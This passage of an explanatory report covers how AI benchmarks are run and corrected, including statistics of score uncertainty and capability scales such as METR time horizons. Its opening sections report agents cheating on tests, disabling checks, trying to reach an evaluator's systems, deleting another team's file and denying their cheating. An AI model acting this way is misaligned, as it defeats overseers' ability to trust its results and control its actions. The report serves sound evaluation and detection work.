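| Cybench | Searching the web for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These are minimum figures from 2025. The first three are too small to matter much, but 4.8 per cent could easily change a ranking.

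Newer results suggest a bigger problem. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by UK AISI, found that every model in its analysis of cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. More capable models did not consistently cheat more in these tests, although an earlier study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, which used deliberately impossible tasks, found that they generally cheated more.

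In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

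The difference between those two models is far too large to be chance. Smaller differences are less certain, because the confidence intervals can be wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1 per cent, for instance, has an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its figures measure how readily a model cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios and can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, for example, doesn't mean that 62.8 per cent of its successes elsewhere are false.

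Cheating can also spread when agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. Evaluators who let agents share a record of their work should therefore delete cheats from it rather than label them. They also can't treat such runs as independent, because a single shortcut may produce many of the successes.

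### Correcting a score for cheating

Suppose an agent makes n attempts, of which h are honest successes and c are successes by cheating. An evaluator can count the cheats as successes, count them as failures or leave them out. The table uses an invented example of 100 attempts, with 50 honest successes, 20 cheats and 30 failures. Its last column shows how the choice changed METR's (2026) measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

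| Treatment of cheats | Formula | Invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | (h + c) / n | 70% | Over 270 hours |
| Left out | h / (n − c) | 62.5% | 71 hours |
| Failure | h / n | 50% | 11.3 hours |

METR normally counts cheats as failures. This makes sense when judging whether a model does its work properly, because a customer gains nothing from a repair that passes the tests without fixing the fault. But it can understate dangerous capabilities, because a model that cheated might also have been able to complete the task honestly. In the example, the agent's honest success rate could be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent.

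Excluding cheating attempts works if they are spread evenly across the tasks. If models cheat mostly on hard tasks, excluding those attempts raises the score by removing tasks the models would have found difficult. The exclusion also left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

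CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding rare cheats and automatically marking common ones as failures. If there is time, it is better to close the loophole and rerun the affected items. Otherwise, evaluators should publish the results of all three treatments, as METR did.

All of these corrections depend on finding the cheating. If reviewers catch a share d of cases, the true number is roughly the number caught divided by d. For example, suppose a model passes 70 per cent of items, and reviewers find that it cheated to pass 5 per cent of all items. If they catch half of all cases, it cheated on about 10 per cent, and its corrected score is about 60 per cent. Evaluators can estimate d using transcripts in which people have already found cheating, but the estimate will probably be too high, because these transcripts exclude the cheating that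 everyone missed.

### From checklists to transcript review

Early attempts to improve benchmarks focused on how to build them. BetterBench, which Anka Reuel and colleagues published in 2024, assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. The benchmarks varied widely in quality, and most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to reproduce. Bean and colleagues' 2025 checklist gave more attention to construct validity, and the 2026 government guidance extended the advice to running tests and reporting results.

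Checklists help catch careless work, but SWE-bench Verified had problems without being especially careless. Some of them appeared only after its release, as models trained on more of the web and got better at finding loopholes. Evaluators therefore have to recheck a benchmark each time they test a new model.

Evaluators detect cheating mainly by reading transcripts. CAISI uses several AI reviewers and gives them the intended solution so that they can recognise an unintended one. It deliberately made the first versions flag too much, because people could discard false alarms but would never see a cheat that the reviewers had missed. UK AISI also has people review transcripts for every capability result it publishes.

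Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. In UK AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. An alternative is to plant a shortcut whose use a program can detect, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does for a set of coding tasks. This reliably counts uses of the planted shortcut but may miss other shortcuts the model finds itself.

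Evaluators can prevent some cheating by restricting internet access. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and allows only approved websites in its cybersecurity tests. When Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15 per cent, according to CAISI's *Background*. Some of that drop may have come from losing legitimate uses of the site. Evaluators also differ in whether they allow internet access. CAISI had been allowing it on SWE-bench Verified when it discovered from other groups' published transcripts that they ran the test offline.

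### Secret and fresh items

Keeping items secret is the simplest protection against leaks, and Gray Swan does this with its benchmarks. The developer of a commercial model still receives the questions when the model runs on the developer's servers, so evaluators also need an agreement about what the developer may keep. However, outsiders cannot check a secret answer key. Epoch AI could review SWE-bench Verified because it was public. A reasonable compromise is to publish a representative sample of the items and let independent reviewers inspect the rest.

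Makers of public benchmarks can password-protect the files or add a canary string, a unique piece of text marking documents that developers should keep out of training data. The string only works if developers filter for it and nobody copies the test items without it.

Items written after a model's training ended cannot be in its training data, which is why NIST's new testing programme relies on unseen data. But the items must be new in substance, because a model may still remember the answer to a question written last week if it is about a bug fixed in 2022. A model with web access may also find the answer to a new item once someone has posted it.

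### Questions whose answers do not yet exist

Forecasting tests ask about events that haven't happened, so there is no answer to leak and no answer key to get wrong in advance. The wording of a question can still be ambiguous.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. The new gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), which implies a standard error of about 3 points. The result is therefore compatible with a lead of about 6 points for either side and does not show that bots and professionals are equal.

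Selection matters here too. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points. Some of the top ten's lead over the full group must be skill, but if Metaculus picked them for their results on the same questions, luck would also raise their score, as it does for the best of many variants on Chatbot Arena. Four of the professionals individually beat every bot.

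These tests are slow, since evaluators may wait months for the answers, and they cover only one kind of ability. They can also measure something narrower than forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. On some of ForecastBench's questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the list did worse than the price they had received. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters, some of whom would look good by luck. A program that repeated the price would thus have done better than most of them. Evaluators could withhold the price or give credit only for improving on it.

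## How much uncertainty a score carries

Suppose one model scores 88 per cent on a benchmark of 198 items and another scores 84 per cent, a gap of eight items. The first model may be better, or it may have got eight more items right by chance. Statisticians can estimate how likely such a gap is to arise by chance, but the evaluator first has to decide what the score should describe.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

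*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the items in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the whole population of similar items.

If each model in the example always gives the same answer to a given question, rerunning the test won't change the scores, so the first model's eight-item lead in benchmark accuracy is certain. But the second model might do better on a new set of 198 similar questions, so the first model's lead in generalized accuracy is still uncertain. NIST notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

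Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when users care about the specific items on the benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and a set of important unsolved problems. Most users of a score need generalized accuracy, because they will ask the model questions that aren't on the benchmark.

### More items and more runs

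The uncertainty in generalized accuracy has two sources, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates for language models. If a model attempts each of n items K times, then

variance of the mean score = B / n + W / (nK)

B is the between-item variance, or how much the model's chance of success differs from one item to the next. W is the within-item variance, or how much the model's results vary when it repeats the same item. The standard error is the square root of the total. For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so the between-item term drops out.

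In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, so B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The standard errors for 198 items are as follows:

| Runs per item | Standard error of benchmark accuracy | Standard error of generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
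| 100 | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |

More runs can make benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes, but they cannot bring the error in generalized accuracy below about 2.1 points, because they add no information about items outside the benchmark. Adding new items reduces both errors. Running 396 items once each gives an error of 2.5 points in generalized accuracy, the same as running 198 items four times each, and requires half as many answers. Good new items are expensive to write, though, so repeated runs are often still the practical choice.

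A common mistake is to count every answer as a separate item. With ten runs of 198 items, this would give a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 2.2.

Setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between runs does not solve the problem either. On a true-or-false test, the model would then always choose its likelier answer, so a 60 per cent chance of success would become 100 per cent and a 40 per cent chance would become zero. In Miller's example, this removes W, the variance within questions, but triples B, the variance between questions, to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for a single ordinary run, and more runs can no longer reduce it.

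### Comparing two models on the same items

For a single run, the standard error of the 88 per cent score is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 198), or 2.3 points. This is the ordinary formula that the saturation index adapts. The 84 per cent score has an error of 2.6 points. If the two results are independent, the error of the difference is

√(2.3² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.5 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 4-point lead therefore runs from about −3 to +11 points, so the lead is not statistically significant.

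That calculation treats the models as if they had answered different sets of questions of similar difficulty. They answered the same questions, and models tend to get the same ones wrong. An evaluator with the results for each question can account for this overlap. The table gives an invented breakdown that matches the two scores.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 158 items | 16 items |
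| First model wrong | 8 items | 16 items |

The correlation r between the two models' item scores is about 0.5 here. A paired comparison subtracts the variation that they share:

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂) ≈ 2.5 points

The interval narrows to about −1 to +9 points, which still includes zero. All the evidence about which model is better comes from the 24 items where only one of them succeeded, and these split 16 to 8. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 15 per cent of the time.

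A larger benchmark could settle the matter. To detect a true difference δ in 80 per cent of studies, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

items, where V is the variance of the difference on one item. Without pairing, V is 0.24 in the example, so a 4-point difference requires about 1,180 items. Pairing halves V and brings the requirement down to about 590. With only 198 items, a study would detect the difference about 21 per cent of the time without pairing and 37 per cent with it.

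Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is often close to the standard error of one model's score. For models with similar scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their results on the same questions, so that value seems realistic.

Wang also found that repeated runs are particularly useful in paired comparisons. When two models tend to fail the same items, pairing cancels out most of the between-item variance. The remaining variance is largely between runs, and averaging can reduce it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with one run and no pairing, two models that score around 50 per cent must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

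Outsiders can do a paired comparison only if they have the results for each item. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) looked at 16 sources that claimed a compressed model performed as well as the original and found that none had released the item-level results needed to check the claim. A file of those results takes up only a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand items.

### Mixed models

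NIST AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators consider a generalized linear mixed model. This is a statistical model that estimates the abilities of the AI systems and the difficulties of the items from all the results together. A standard form is

log( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ) = aⱼ − dᵢ, with dᵢ drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ²

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that system j gets item i right, aⱼ is the system's ability and dᵢ is the item's difficulty. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The model is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed and the difficulties as random draws from a population. It is closely related to item response theory.

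For example, a system with an ability of 2 has an 88 per cent chance of correctly answering an item of average difficulty, 50 per cent for an item of difficulty 2 and 98 per cent for one of difficulty −2. Its generalized accuracy is the average over all difficulties. If σ is 2, this average is about 78 per cent, which is below 88 per cent because hard items lower the system's chance more than easy ones raise it.

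Evaluators can add terms for other influences. UK AISI uses a Bayesian version, which gives a probability for each possible value, and points out that such models can isolate each factor's contribution. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used a mixed model to estimate how web search affected accuracy. The model included a separate term for each prompt because every prompt appeared under several conditions.

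### NIST's results for 22 models

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but quite different intervals. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by √n, gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, and valid but imprecise for generalized accuracy. Running more trials per item narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The mixed model's extra precision depends on additional assumptions, so it is useful only if they are roughly right.

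GPQA's question writers rated the difficulty of their questions with labels such as "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert". The median estimated difficulty for models was almost the same across these three groups, though the easier labels covered a wider range. Chemistry questions were clearly harder for the models than physics or biology questions. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions difficult, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In either case, a test maker who wants questions that are hard for models should try them on models rather than rely on the writers' labels.

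The mixed model also shows where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, their results varied less when they repeated the same question but more from one question to another. When answers are simply right or wrong, the variance between questions (B) and the variance between repeated runs of the same question (W) add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average score. The two tasks therefore give about the same standard error after one run. Further runs would reduce that error more on the logic task, while the table task needs more questions.

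### Where the assumptions fail

The most doubtful assumption is that the items are a random sample from some population. Nobody has a list of all graduate-level science questions to draw 198 from at random. Benchmark makers write or collect what they can, and they may discard items that are too easy or that are difficult to grade. At best, the interval applies to performance on other items that the same people would have produced in the same way. SWE-bench Verified covers only Python projects, so an interval around its scores is weak evidence of how well a model would repair a banking system written in Java.

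Many items also come in groups. MGSM, for instance, contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will often fail it in German too, so the 2,500 items contain less information than 2,500 separate problems would. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an adjustment for this grouping. On MGSM the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 items give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted error was three times the unadjusted one.

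The usual confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that these intervals are usually far too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a model solves all 30 problems on a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, yet the true success rate could be as low as about 90 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The paper recommends alternatives, including Bayesian methods, and provides software for them.

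Repeated runs may not be independent either. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that results often vary more than simple sampling would predict, especially for agents. One possible cause is a slow web service that makes an agent fail many tasks in the same run. Ten runs in one afternoon could all share this fault, which would make their close agreement misleading.

### The bias in the top score

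Even when every score is unbiased, the highest score on a leaderboard is probably too high, because the leading model is likely to be both good and lucky. The same effect occurs when a developer picks the best of many variants, but ranking different developers' models produces it without anyone gaming the test.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates a leaderboard's top score by simulating new leaderboards from existing results. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all 173 models on that draw, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average excess down to match a test of 500 tasks.

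The correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2 to 78.3 per cent. This correction is small, but so are the advances that developers announce. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The ranking is even less certain. The leaders came first in 30.5 and 29.0 per cent of the draws, against 26.4 per cent for the model in third place, and the test could not reliably order the 13 models in the leading group. Of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues studied, 12 had more than one model in the leading group.

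In a test that ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The theory behind it assumes that some models are exactly tied. This is rarely true, but it is a fair approximation when the leaders are close together, and a model that is far ahead needs little correction.

### Errors outside the interval

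All of these methods estimate sampling error, the uncertainty from using a limited number of items and runs. A confidence interval does not cover errors that affect every run in the same direction, such as those from a poor prompt template, leaked items or wrong answer keys. It also does not account for gaps like the one between GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which came from different harnesses.

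Differences between organisations give some idea of how large these errors are. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compared scores that different organisations had reported for the same model on the same measure. In 94 of 181 groups, the results differed by more than 5 per cent. Some of these differences must be due to chance, which the 5 per cent threshold does not account for. But if a model averages 86 per cent on 198 items, two single runs would differ by more than 5 points at most about 15 per cent of the time. Differences in set-up therefore probably explain many of the gaps, although scores on smaller benchmarks would vary more.

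Evaluators can measure some of these errors by changing the test conditions. If switching between reasonable harnesses typically changes the difference between two models' scores by 5 points, and the sampling error is 2.5 points, the combined uncertainty is √(5² + 2.5²), or about 5.6 points. Even an unlimited number of questions would only reduce it to 5 points, so trying another harness is a better use of money than writing more questions.

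AI graders are another source of uncertainty that evaluators can test. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) argues that leaderboards with AI graders leave out the variation in the graders' verdicts, and that evaluators wrongly assume a fixed version and a temperature of zero make a grader stable. It recommends running the grader several times and widening the score's interval to reflect the variation. Omissions like this may be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Solomon Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If so, a reported standard error of 2.5 points should be between about 4 and 6.

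When a benchmark measures the wrong construct, the error is harder to deal with. It has no agreed size in percentage points, so evaluators have to describe it in words.

### How often developers report uncertainty

Patchy evidence suggests that developers still publish many results without a usable interval. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the safety reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three developers had used a version of the same virology test, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so reporting elsewhere was probably worse.

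Research papers are not much better at reporting uncertainty. Few of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review used any statistics to compare models. In a related field, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined studies of AI in hiring and found that 21 of 28 reports of results gave no measure of variability.

Ian Arawjo writes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that developers seem to be adding more error bars to their charts. Most of these bars extend one standard error either way, often without a clear label, and so have only about a 68 per cent chance of covering the true value. If two models are equally good and their results are independent, two such bars of equal length will still fail to overlap about 16 per cent of the time, so a gap between bars doesn't prove a difference, though readers tend to assume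 it does. METR's time-horizon chart was the only one Arawjo found with labelled 95 per cent intervals.

Even a clearly labelled error bar may leave out important uncertainty. Anthropic said some of its recent error bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems", which suggests that they cover variation between runs but not the choice of problems. Wang criticises the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 agent tasks, for the same omission. Such intervals are valid for accuracy on the benchmark itself but too narrow for claims about similar tasks in general.

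*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires at least a confidence interval, a standard error or a similar measure with each result. For full credit, developers must also give the number of runs and label the uncertainty clearly. Readers would still need to know whether the interval accounts for how the score might vary with new test items, or only with new runs.

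## Placing models and tests on a common scale

A paired comparison only works for models that were given the same test, and models from different years rarely were. Today's best models would score close to 100 per cent on most tests from 2021, and models from 2021 would get almost nothing right on today's tests. To compare such models, researchers estimate model ability and test difficulty on a single scale.

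### One equation for ability and difficulty

The usual method is item response theory. Psychologists developed it for human test takers, and the mixed model that NIST recommends is a close relative. Ho and colleagues adapted it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), where they treat each benchmark as a single item:

expected score = logistic( slope × (ability − difficulty) )

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The test's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability, so a steep slope separates models sharply, but only over a narrow range of abilities.

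Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 88 per cent on test X, which has a difficulty of 0. Its log-odds, log(0.88 / 0.12), are about 2, so Model A's ability is about 2. Model B scores 50 per cent on test Y, which has a difficulty of 2, so Model B's ability is also 2. The models are about equally able, although they took different tests and their scores are 38 points apart.

This conclusion depends on test Y being 2 units harder than test X. The scores of A and B contain no information about that gap, so it has to be estimated from other models that took both tests. If model C scored 50 per cent on X and 12 per cent on Y, its log-odds are 0 and −2, which puts the tests 2 units apart. If C had scored 27 per cent on Y, the gap would be 1 unit, and B would be rated 1 unit weaker than A. If no model had taken both tests, an evaluator could add 10 to Y's difficulty and to the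 ability of every model that took Y, and the equation would fit the scores just as well.

One linking model is enough only if the tests have the same slope. If the slopes differ, at least two are needed, and in practice many more, because each linking score has some error.

Scores near the ceiling give poor estimates of ability. With a slope of 1, going from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.04 units of ability, while going from 98 to 99 per cent adds 0.70, about 17.6 times as much. On a test of 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, one percentage point is about two items. The standard error of the ability estimate grows from 0.14 units at 50 per cent to 0.71 at 99 per cent. Faulty items also distort the estimate more near the ceiling. If two of the 198 answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores 99 per cent, and its estimated ability is 4.6 units above the test's difficulty,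 however able it really is.

Index makers therefore have to replace saturated tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index and added simulated office projects and questions about long PDF documents. It had delayed changes to keep the index stable through several major launches. When an index is a simple average of test scores, replacing tests can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Item response theory can correct for the difference in difficulty if enough models have taken both the old and new tests.

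### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this equation for the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and the typical model has been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*). The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By the end of 2025, it had calculated values for other models on the same scale.

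| Model | Release | Index | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point gain is about four months of progress at that rate.

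An earlier analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The score has since risen by 3 points, probably because new benchmark results changed the fit. Comparisons between models should therefore use scores that Epoch AI calculated at the same time.

Lee also calculated separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A single overall number works fairly well because models that do better on one test tend to do better on others. But when two models are close, which one ranks higher can depend on the mix of tests.

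Epoch AI has also used the index to measure the speed of progress, and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), it compared four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those three measures focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where such models are strongest. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no clear acceleration.

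### Prediction loss and Anthropic's index

Benchmarks are not the only possible basis for a scale. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(correct token)

A lower loss is better. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this measure for the company's models since GPT-3.5. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he proposed using it to compare developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor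 their models well enough.

Loss has no answer key and is not capped at 100 per cent, and it can show changes that saturated tests miss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and had since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's loss curve. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A summary of the post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists these figures, with abilities measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

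| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, ability rose 22 points with almost no change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Loss is therefore a weak indicator of a finished model's capability unless the rest of its training stays the same.

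Kaplan also warns that developers could change their loss through the training mix or the format of the test text, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so comply with a limit on loss. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels.

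Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That is more sensible than relying on loss alone, but according to a summary of the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's capability index combines internal and external tests, and outsiders cannot rerun the internal ones. Anthropic's values for these four models and three versions of Claude Sonnet are all within three points of Epoch AI's. This suggests that neither fit contains a gross error. It is weaker evidence that both measure the right thing, because they share a method and probably some of the public benchmarks.

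### A scale measured in hours

METR's time horizon has a unit that people already use. To set the difficulty of a task, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve, as it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

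P(success) = logistic( slope × (log h − log t) )

Here t is the human working time for a task and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The equation is the same as before, except that a task's difficulty is the logarithm of t instead of an estimate from other models' results. METR can therefore place a new model on the scale without a chain of overlapping tests.

With a slope of 1 and natural logarithms, the success rate simplifies to h / (h + t), where h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task. A model with a horizon of 4 hours would complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could change the result.

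A horizon of 4 hours refers to how long tasks take people who are new to the project, not how long a model can work alone. An employee who knows the code might need far less time. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Length explains only part of a task's difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its results varied widely among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

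In its original paper, METR estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter, but the horizons themselves are imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar horizon if METR counts runs in which it cheated as failures, and a far longer one otherwise.

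### Why METR is running out of tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50 per cent at a length beyond those tested. In May 2026, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

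Long tasks are expensive to calibrate. Time Horizon 1.1, a larger task set that METR released in January 2026, contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid programmers in its 2025 trial, paying three people to attempt a single 40-hour task would cost $18,000.

The larger task set made the estimates more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate (METR, 2026). But the larger set also shifted the estimates for models that were themselves unchanged. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. For models released since 2024, the estimated doubling time fell from 109 to 89 days.

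It is harder to say whether growth is speeding up. METR found in 2025 that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A later re-analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that several growth curves fit the data about equally well. Assuming steady exponential growth, it estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Over a year, that interval corresponds to growth by a factor of 5 to 9.5. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact. The re-analysis also argues that METR's 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too long, because METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignores how much harder some tasks of that length are.

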